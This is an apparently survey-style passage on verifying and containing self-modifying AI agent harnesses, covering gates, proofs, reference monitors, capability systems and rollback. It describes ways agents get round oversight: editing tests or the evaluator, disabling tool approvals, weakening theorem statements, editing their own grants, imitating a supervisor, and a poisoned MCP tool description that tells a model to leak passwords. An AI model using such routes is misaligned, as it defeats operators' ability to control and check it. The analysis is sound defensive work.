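Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched pairs of runs, using four models on each of four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. Replay rejected 383 proposals, of which 211 improved the original failure but made a protected case worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have admitted all 211.

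These 211 proposals are about a quarter of the roughly 800 decided by replay. The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because the gate used at most two protected cases each time, and these weren't chosen for their relevance. It could also be lower, because agents behave differently from run to run and a score may fall by 0.05 by chance. The researchers didn't repeat replays to see how often the verdict would change.

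Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, though the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the agents without the harness wrote no rules. Tayebati and colleagues say the missing experiment is one in which agents adopt the same rules immediately. The harness also made runs about 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waits while the evaluator scores each turn.

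When replay is impossible, the harness uses a weaker test. It puts the rule into use and checks whether the original failure recurs in the next three sessions. If there is no earlier record, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. This test has no protected cases. The harness used only this test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because replay would have meant rebuilding the environment for each candidate rule. It rejected no candidate rules in four runs.

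### What a regression margin leaves uncovered

A rule can lower every protected score by 0.04 and still pass. To prevent such losses from adding up, a second check replays the recorded cases with all active rules together and reports a failure if any score has fallen by 0.05 or more. It can't limit losses on unrecorded tasks, or small losses spread across many tasks.

In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna went from an average of 13 active rules in the first quarter to 70 in the last. Every rule had passed the gate, but the agent's average score went from 0.017 above that of the agent without the harness to 0.016 below it. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well.

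No margin is acceptable for a safety property, and five replays would usually miss a rare violation. Comparing scores before and after a change also misses existing faults, because an agent that sent forbidden messages both before and after the change hasn't got worse. This study measured task performance, though Tayebati and colleagues note that the gate could also use safety signals.

They also assume the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the recorded cases or the record of admitted rules, but it could write a rule that causes harm the measurements don't detect.

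### Writing down what a change is supposed to preserve

A proof or test can be more useful if each proposal states in advance what it is meant to do. Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes a record of this kind, called a HarnessMutation. It covers changes to prompts, workflows, tests and reusable code, and carries a "change contract" with six fields. For the earlier update that lets the operator pause some destinations, the record might contain:

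| Field | Entry for the new `allowed` |
|---|---|
| Component modified | The body of `allowed` |
| Failure to be fixed | The agent keeps writing to a server that is down |
| Expected improvement | Fewer failed deliveries |
| Invariants preserved | Messages go only to members of L, and `approved` doesn't change |
| Evaluation that could refute the change | A proof of the contract, and tests with paused destinations |
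| Conditions for rollback | Messages to destinations that aren't paused stop going out |

A component begins as experimental and can become validated, trusted and canonical. It can also be deprecated if it proves unsafe or stops being useful. A graph records relationships between components, such as which test validated a function and which other functions it depends on. If a test is found to be faulty, the graph can show which components passed it and need checking again.

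Garralda-Barrio's proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its field for invariants records a claim, which someone still has to prove or test. One suggested formula scores components by subtracting risk from a weighted sum that includes performance and reuse, so a dangerous component could still score well if it is useful enough. A rule such as "no message leaves L" should therefore be a condition for admission rather than a term in that sum. *Code as Agent Harness*, the survey on which Garralda-Barrio builds, proposes sending risky changes to a person after automatic tests.

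The rollback field is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an update may destroy information that the old version needs. *EvoUndo* (2026) addresses this by requiring a change to come with a verified way to recover from it before the change can become permanent. If m is the change and s the old state, the harness reconstructs the old state as

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), R)

where u is the recovery procedure, w(s) is a record of values that the harness saved before the change, and R lists the resources that the change allocated. If an update overwrites `approved`, for instance, w(s) has to contain the old list.

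### What a verdict has to be tied to

A gate can reach the right verdict and the harness can still install the wrong code. Suppose the agent writes a new `allowed` to a file, and the harness does this:

```
if accepts(read("allowed.py")):
    install(read("allowed.py"))
```

The harness reads the file twice. If the agent, or a script it left running, changes the file between the two reads, the harness installs code that the gate never examined. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The harness can avoid it by reading the file once and using the same bytes for both steps:

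```
code = read("allowed.py")
if accepts(code):
    install(code)
```

If the check takes hours or happens on another machine, the gate can store a cryptographic hash of the checked bytes, a short value that in practice no other file will share. The harness then hashes the bytes it is about to install and compares the two values. The hash has to cover the state transformer too, since a correct function can start from badly converted data.

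The verdict also depends on other code. If the new `allowed` calls a library function that tidies up addresses, replacing that function later can break `allowed` without changing its code. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) warns that simple code replacement can silently break modules that depend on the replaced one. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) similarly notes that shared data can carry a fault beyond the edited module.

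For a modular proof, the gate needs to record only the contracts that the proof used. The replacement rule then determines which later changes matter. A test runs everything at once, so its result applies only to the combination of code, prompts and model that ran. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a runtime in which every operation passes through a common interface that records the component's identity, so an evaluation can be linked to the version that ran.

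Two changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose both `plan` and `send` test the destination, and one proposal removes the test from `plan` while another removes it from `send`. Each proposal is safe alone because the other function still has the test. But if the gate checks both against the current harness and admits both, no test remains. The gate should therefore record which version of the harness it checked each proposal against, and recheck the second proposal after admitting the first. Fixed contracts would also catch the problem, because a `send` without the test breaks the replacement rule.

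The third dependency is the state in which the new code will start. The Gödel machine's theorem specifies a time t₁, after which it is no longer useful. A proof based on an invariant lasts longer because it covers every state that satisfies the invariant, so the harness can install the update at any permitted update point. A test usually starts from one prepared state. If the outbox was empty during the test but contains a message to `evil.example` at the swap, the test result doesn't apply.

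Finally, a verdict is only as reliable as the test that produced it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, grants a new tool write access, and then disables the approval that governed the tool. A record that described all three changes as self-improvement would hide the difference between them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* lists tampering with the evaluator as a recurring failure. The gate should record the version of its tests with each verdict and keep the tests where the agent can't edit them.

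### Approvals tied to a name

People's approvals can go out of date in the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools that run on other servers. A server lists each tool's name, description and parameters. The harness passes this list to the model, which uses it to decide when and how to call each tool.

Suppose a user reads the description of a tool called `save_note`, finds it harmless and approves it for all future use. The harness stores the approval under the name `save_note`. A week later, the server adds an instruction to the description, telling the model to include the user's passwords in every note. Because the name is the same, the harness applies the old approval without prompting the user again. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

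The user approved the description, but the approval is tied to the name. As with a new memory, the prompt changes but the harness's code doesn't. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* mentions a reported vulnerability that also arose from text reaching the model. The coding program Cursor had access to a Supabase database through MCP, and user-supplied text could take effect with the agent's authority.

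The harness can store a hash of the description and parameters with the approval, and ask the user to approve the tool again if either changes. This doesn't protect against new behaviour, because the tool's code runs on the server, where its owner can replace it without changing anything the harness can see. A harness that can't inspect the code has to treat the tool as able to do anything with the data it receives.

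### The cost of proving again

Every change to the code, the contracts or the data format can require a new proof, and proofs have taken a lot of work to write. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. If proofs take that much work, few developers could prove every patch correct, let alone patches that an agent writes several times a day.

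AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with tools from the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Earlier work on this scale took years of expert effort. The proofs also revealed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

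EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of the libraries' existing fuzzing programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing means running code on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

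These proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But if a hot swap installs the same source compiled with a newer compiler, the bytes can differ, and the old proof may not apply to them. How much of the proof has to change depends on whether it covers each function separately, using contracts, or the program as a whole.

A gate can check a proof without having to find it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a language model can safely write proofs even if it often makes mistakes, because a small, verified proof checker rejects the invalid ones. The agent that proposes a new `allowed` could submit a proof with it, and the gate would only run the checker. The agent would then do most of the computation, and a failed proof search would delay its patch without letting an unsafe one through.

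Someone still has to specify what the proof should establish. "This program doesn't crash" means much the same for every library, which helps explain how Claude could prove it for 123 of them. A proof of that wouldn't have exposed the faulty `allowed` that accepted `badexample.com`, because that function never crashes. A harness needs its own contracts, which its developers can write once and reuse for every later replacement. The gate must supply the contract for each proof, because an agent that chose its own might prove only that `allowed` returns true or false.

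## Properties enforced from outside the replaceable code

A gate has to check every replacement, which adds overhead to each swap. The alternative is to enforce the property in a component that the agent can't replace. If only that component can reach the network, the toy harness's property holds no matter what the agent's own functions do, so nobody has to recheck them after a swap.

### A separate gateway for the toy harness

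Suppose the operator splits the toy harness into two processes. The first is the harness as before, but the operating system denies it network access, and its `send` function hands each message to the second process:

```
def send(dest, msg):
    pass_to_gateway(dest, msg)
```

The second process, the gateway, loads the operator's list for itself and does the writing:

```
approved = load_list()
while True:
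    dest, msg = receive_from_harness()
    if dest in approved:
        network_write(dest, msg)
```

The proof now covers only the gateway. The gateway's `approved` starts equal to L, no later line changes it, and the gateway writes only to its members. This proof treats the whole harness as arbitrary, not just the model's output as the earlier proof did. It needs no contract for `plan`, `allowed` or `send`, so the agent can replace all three at any moment, even in the middle of a call.

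The gateway would have stopped the forbidden messages in the earlier examples. If a stale copy of `allowed` accepts `badexample.com`, the gateway still refuses the message. It also refuses the message to `evil.example` that neither the old `plan` nor the new `send` checked, and the message that the old version left in the outbox. The version of `allowed` that adds destinations to `approved` changes only the harness's copy of the list.

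The gateway doesn't help with liveness, since an agent that installs a broken `plan` may never send anything. The operator also has to get the gateway's test right. If the test compared only the ends of addresses, as the faulty `allowed` did, `badexample.com` would get through.

Security engineers call a component like this a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972. Every relevant access must go through the monitor, the program it governs must be unable to modify it, and it must be small and simple enough to verify. The original `allowed` fails the first two, because a new `run` could skip it and the agent could replace it. The gateway meets both if the harness has no other route to the network and can't write to the gateway's code, memory or list.

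*Ring-0 by Default* concludes that only defences outside the model can meet the first two criteria, but adds that moving a check outside is not enough. If the monitor is a language model, the text of the action it reads and judges may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

### What a monitor can and can't enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. Let ok be the test that the monitor applies to an execution. The monitor sees one execution and no others, so the policy must be a condition that each execution meets or fails by itself. The test must also satisfy two conditions:

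¬ok(τ) ⇒ ¬ok(τσ), for every finite execution τ and every continuation σ

¬ok(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that ¬ok(σᵢ)

The first holds because the monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will repair it, since the program might stop before they happen. The second holds because a monitor that rejects an execution must do so after finitely many steps. Together they give Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety.

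Schneider describes monitors as automata that read the program's steps. One example forbids sending anything after reading a file. It starts in a state that permits both and moves at the first file read to a second state, which has no transition for a send. The toy gateway is simpler because its decision depends only on the current message. To enforce the file rule, it would also have to observe the harness's file reads.

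Some policies are out of reach:

- **Eventual results.** A monitor can't make the harness send every approved message, because stopping a program never makes it do more. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If a monitor lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed.
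- **Real time.** "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop the clock. It could enforce a limit of ten program steps.
- **Information flow.** Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A single execution doesn't contain that information.
- **Truth.** Suppose the agent tells an approved customer that a refund has gone through. The gateway can read the message and its destination, but whether the message is true depends on the bank's records.

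A rule against false messages is still a safety property, so the last example meets Schneider's conditions, but the monitor has no way to check whether a message is false. Ray makes this limit explicit by proving that a gate can enforce exactly the safety policies it can represent, given certain yes-or-no facts that something else supplies. If a fallible classifier decides whether an email contains personal information, the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. An operator could make part of the refund rule enforceable by giving the gateway access to the bank's records and requiring refund notices to follow a fixed format.

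A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy than the operator wants. The rule against sending after a file read prevents leaks from files, but it blocks even messages that contain nothing from the file.

According to Schneider, two monitors running together enforce both of their policies. Adding a monitor therefore can't weaken an existing one. By contrast, two changes to the harness can each be safe alone but together remove the only test.

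Schneider also describes merging a monitor into the program by inserting its tests before the relevant instructions. This can add less overhead than a separate process, but it works poorly with hot swapping because a replacement function lacks the tests unless the runtime first passes it through the tool that inserts them. In that case, the agent must not be able to tamper with either the tool or the installation procedure.

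### Judging what a command does

A harness that refuses commands containing `curl` can miss a script that makes the same network request. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid this by judging a command's effects instead of its text. Tether handles each command in three steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
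2. It translates the system calls into abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading one.
3. If the policy permits all the actions, it commits the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether labels files as public or sensitive, and a copy takes the label of its source. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. This is less restrictive than forbidding all messages after a file read, but still cautious, because Tether treats any file a script writes as possibly containing data from the files it read earlier.

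On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks through state that Tether doesn't trace, such as a database or background service, although Tether can detect and block contact with that state. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, which no monitor of this kind could catch without blocking much ordinary work.

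### How L3M limits the programs an agent writes

The gateway relies on the operating system to keep the agent's code away from the network. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that uses a type checker for much of this work. The harness and the tools its agents write for themselves are all in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs.

Each L3M agent has a grant, which lists what it may use, such as directories, Git branches and network hosts. A human writes the first grant. An agent can start child agents, but a child's grant can't exceed its parent's when the child starts.

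When an agent's session starts, L3M turns the grant into capability tokens. A capability token is a value that a program must present in order to do something, and it records how far the permission extends. A network token, for instance, contains the hosts that the agent may contact. Only the module that defines a type of token can create one. In simplified form, a version of `send` for L3M might look like this:

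```
def send (cap : NetCap) (dest msg : String) :=
  NetEffects.fetch cap (request dest msg)
```

This function doesn't check the destination, but it still can't reach a forbidden one. `fetch` requires a token, `send` can't make one, and the code that carries out the request compares the host with those in the token. If the programmer leaves out `cap`, the function doesn't compile.

Suppose an agent writes a program that counts the TODO comments in a project. L3M makes three checks before offering it to the agent as a tool:

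- **The seal.** The program must be a single Lean term that avoids unsafe features, adds no axioms and creates no tokens. L3M checks the form of the source before Lean elaborates it, meaning before Lean works out its types and full meaning, because elaboration can itself run code.
- **The type.** The program must declare which classes of effect it uses, such as reading files or using the network. Its type gives it access to those classes only, so a program that fetches a web page without declaring network use fails the type check.
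- **The surface.** L3M must allow agent-written programs to use the declared classes, and the agent's tokens must cover them.

For a program p written by an agent a, the checks are meant to establish

effects(p) ⊆ declared(p) ⊆ held(a)

where held(a) is what the agent's tokens already permit. The type gives the first inclusion and the surface check gives the second. The seal stops the program from going around the type system.

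These checks gate a program on what it can reach, but they don't cover whether it works correctly. SEVerA's proofs and the test-based gates address correctness. An L3M agent could write a version of `allowed` that returns true for everything, and that version would pass these checks because the token limits the destinations.

A new program becomes a tool only at the agent's next boot, so L3M doesn't swap code in place. The current session keeps the tools it started with, so no call begins in one version and continues in another. Files from an earlier session can still reach the new program, as when the old outbox reached the new `send`. The tokens limit what the program can do with those files, whatever they contain.

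### What L3M proves and what it trusts

One of L3M's headline guarantees is that self-extension adds no authority. The theorem behind it, `sealUsed_admits_only_safe`, proves only that every constant (named definition) an admitted program names directly is itself admitted. The guarantee also depends on trusting Lean's elaborator, the definitions those constants depend on, and the code that carries out each effect.

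Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about individual checks. They argue that the checks work together but don't prove it. They also haven't proved that a malicious Lean file can't affect the machine while L3M is loading it. A separate program examines every build for code that forges tokens, but it hasn't been proved correct either. They write that "there is no session-wide safety theorem", and that a permitted action is still permitted when it is taken for a bad reason.

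L3M's trusted base, the code that must be correct for its guarantees to hold, includes:

- Lean's kernel and compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel
- Git and three other programs
- a set of certificate authorities
- the model provider's interface

It also includes the record of grants, which ordinary agents can't write. This is much more than the gateway's few lines, but the gateway also depends on an operating system, a Python interpreter and whatever starts it.

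*Agent libOS* (2026) pursues the same aim with checks at run time and reports no unauthorised effects among the 119 that its tests counted. This is evidence only about those cases, whereas L3M's theorems cover every input to the checks they describe.

Limiting an agent's authority can reduce the number of tasks it solves. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks with a shell, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects it could undo or whose use a token limited. Claude Code, running the same model with all its permission checks off, solved 59.5%, though the developers hadn't yet tuned L3M's prompts. Letting agents write their own tools raised the restricted score from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether self-extension is useful.

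### Approvals tied to the approved bytes

L3M ties some human approvals to a hash, as a careful harness would for an MCP tool's description. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but only a human can approve it for use. The approval command hashes the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, then stores the result where no agent session can write. If any of those files change, L3M refuses to run the Makefile until a human approves it again. The model can't supply any arguments when L3M runs the Makefile.

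Because the approval covers exact bytes, L3M doesn't need to prompt the user again at each run. Fewer prompts should help people take each one seriously. Eisenach and colleagues cite a study in which users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that frequent prompts get little attention.

The hash doesn't cover the source code that the Makefile compiles, and the agent can still edit that code. Compiling code can also run parts of it, so Eisenach and colleagues say a build needs its own sandbox. In their design for larger builds, one agent writes and compiles the code, and another runs the compiled program but can't change it. The second agent receives the program by its hash, so the first agent's edits can't alter what the second one runs.

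### Undoing a swap and undoing its effects

Restoring an old function doesn't reverse what the new one did. Suppose the agent installs the version of `allowed` that adds every requested destination to `approved`, and the operator then restores the old function. If the agent has already requested `evil.example`, that address is still on the harness's `approved` list and the old function will accept it, so the operator has to restore the list as well as the code.

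L3M keeps a journal for files. Before a file tool writes, L3M saves the old bytes in Git's object store, and at the end of each turn it groups that turn's saved files into one commit. To return to an earlier turn, it restores every file changed since then and resets the agent's branches. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a saved file comes back exactly as it was, assuming Git returns the bytes it stored. The guarantee lasts only until Git clears out old data, and it doesn't cover anything that has left the machine.

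*EvoUndo* tests whether a model can write the recovery procedure for its own changes. A model proposed changes to simulated harnesses for 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes made the required improvement. Of those, 197 (41%) failed a test of recovery from many starting states. For example, a model might raise a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 and write a recovery procedure that sets it to 30. That procedure works from the original state, but it is wrong if the harness started with another value or no timeout.

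The model then had up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 failed recovery procedures, with general feedback about what had gone wrong, but it repaired none. The main obstacle was the language for writing these procedures, which could restore settings, prompts and tools but not files, network sockets or the order of processing steps. When the researchers added operations for these, the model repaired 180. With more exact feedback but no new operations, it repaired 38.

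Saving the affected data beforehand and copying it back, a simpler method, did better than EvoUndo in another test, where the harness had to undo a change after making a later one. When the two changes affected different parts of the harness, the saved copy worked in all 300 cases, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When they affected the same part, the figures were 159 and 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the saved copy failed. Written recovery procedures therefore make sense mainly for things that a harness can't copy, and these experiments didn't test recovery of such things.

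They also didn't include anything outside the harness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying outside actions in advance by whether another action can compensate for them. A refund can compensate for a wrong charge, but nobody can unsend an email, so actions like sending an email need explicit permission beforehand. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that an agent that replays its earlier steps after a restart can repeat an irreversible action, such as a payment.

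### Can the agent reach the boundary?

The main objection to outside enforcement is that it fails if the swap mechanism can reach the enforcing code. A Python assignment changes only its own process's memory, so moving the test into a gateway that runs as a separate process blocks the most direct way to replace it. In Erlang, separate processes wouldn't be enough, because they share loaded modules.

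The agent might still reach the gateway indirectly. If both processes run under the same user account, the agent may be able to stop the gateway or start an impostor. If it can write to the gateway's source file or list, the change takes effect at the next restart. A privileged updater could also install a new gateway at the agent's request. One can state the requirement as

D ∩ W = ∅

where D is everything the gateway's correctness depends on, including its interpreter and the program that starts it, and W is everything the agent can change, directly or by getting another program to do it. The operator has to work out both sets, and overlooking a single item can undo the guarantee.

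L3M's developers found this problem at two levels. An agent with the `wild` permission can use a shell outside the sandbox and could use it to edit its own grant. The only safeguard is a review step. The problem also arises in L3M's source code, which an agent can work on like any other Lean program. If a change makes one of the main theorems false, L3M no longer builds, but an agent could also weaken the theorem's statement so that the build succeeds. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the optimising agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

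An agent can weaken its own protections without intending any harm. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* describes an attack in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turned off security checks, such as verifying secure web connections. The agent applied these rules to later, harmless tasks. The survey recommends that a harness never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs.

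### A sandbox with locked settings

NVIDIA's OpenShell is a deployed sandbox that keeps these controls outside the agent. NVIDIA argues that an agent with full access and only internal guardrails is "a long-running process policing itself". According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell fixes the restrictions on files and processes when it creates a sandbox. To change them, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one, but the operator can change network rules while the agent is running.

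OpenShell blocks all network connections by default. Each exception names a destination and the programs that may contact it. OpenShell records a hash of each program when it first sees it, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. The hash check wouldn't detect a hot swap inside a Python agent, because the hashed file is the Python interpreter, which the swap doesn't change. But the new function can still contact only the destinations that the interpreter was allowed to reach.

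Operators have to check what these products enforce. If they add rules for individual web requests, OpenShell by default logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA's descriptions of a related product, NemoClaw, conflict. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) lists the agent's configuration directory among the things the agent can't modify. NVIDIA's more recent *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* says the agent can modify it and warns against treating it as a boundary. The same document acknowledges that the agent shares a user account with its supervisor inside the sandbox and can send signals to the supervisor or imitate it.

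### Harm within the agent's authority

Even a boundary that works perfectly permits every action inside it. L3M's threat model assumes that an attacker has taken over the model through text it read, and L3M guarantees only that the model can't exceed its grant. If the grant lets an agent read a secret key and push files to a shared repository, the agent can publish the key. NVIDIA likewise warns that every permitted destination could be used to leak data. The toy gateway would let the agent send a customer list or false information to any address on L.

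Operators can narrow the boundary. For example, the gateway could enforce a safety property such as a limit of 20 messages an hour by counting messages. L3M also sends some calls to a second model for review, and to a human if the two models can't agree. By default, it reviews only calls that it can't undo and that aren't limited by a token. A web request to a permitted host can't be undone, but it goes out without review because the token names the host.

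Another approach is to divide the authority between agents. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can use the network but not read the code. The private agent writes questions to the researcher. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent writes, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information available to both. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

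I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information M can carry. The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it received, however many web pages it visits. If the questions total 100 bytes, the limit is 800 bits.

The bound assumes that M is the only channel between the agents, so message timing must reveal nothing and the agents must share no files. L3M doesn't enforce these conditions. The bound also limits only the amount of information that gets out, and even a small amount can matter. A typical 256-bit encryption key would fit in 32 of the 100 bytes.
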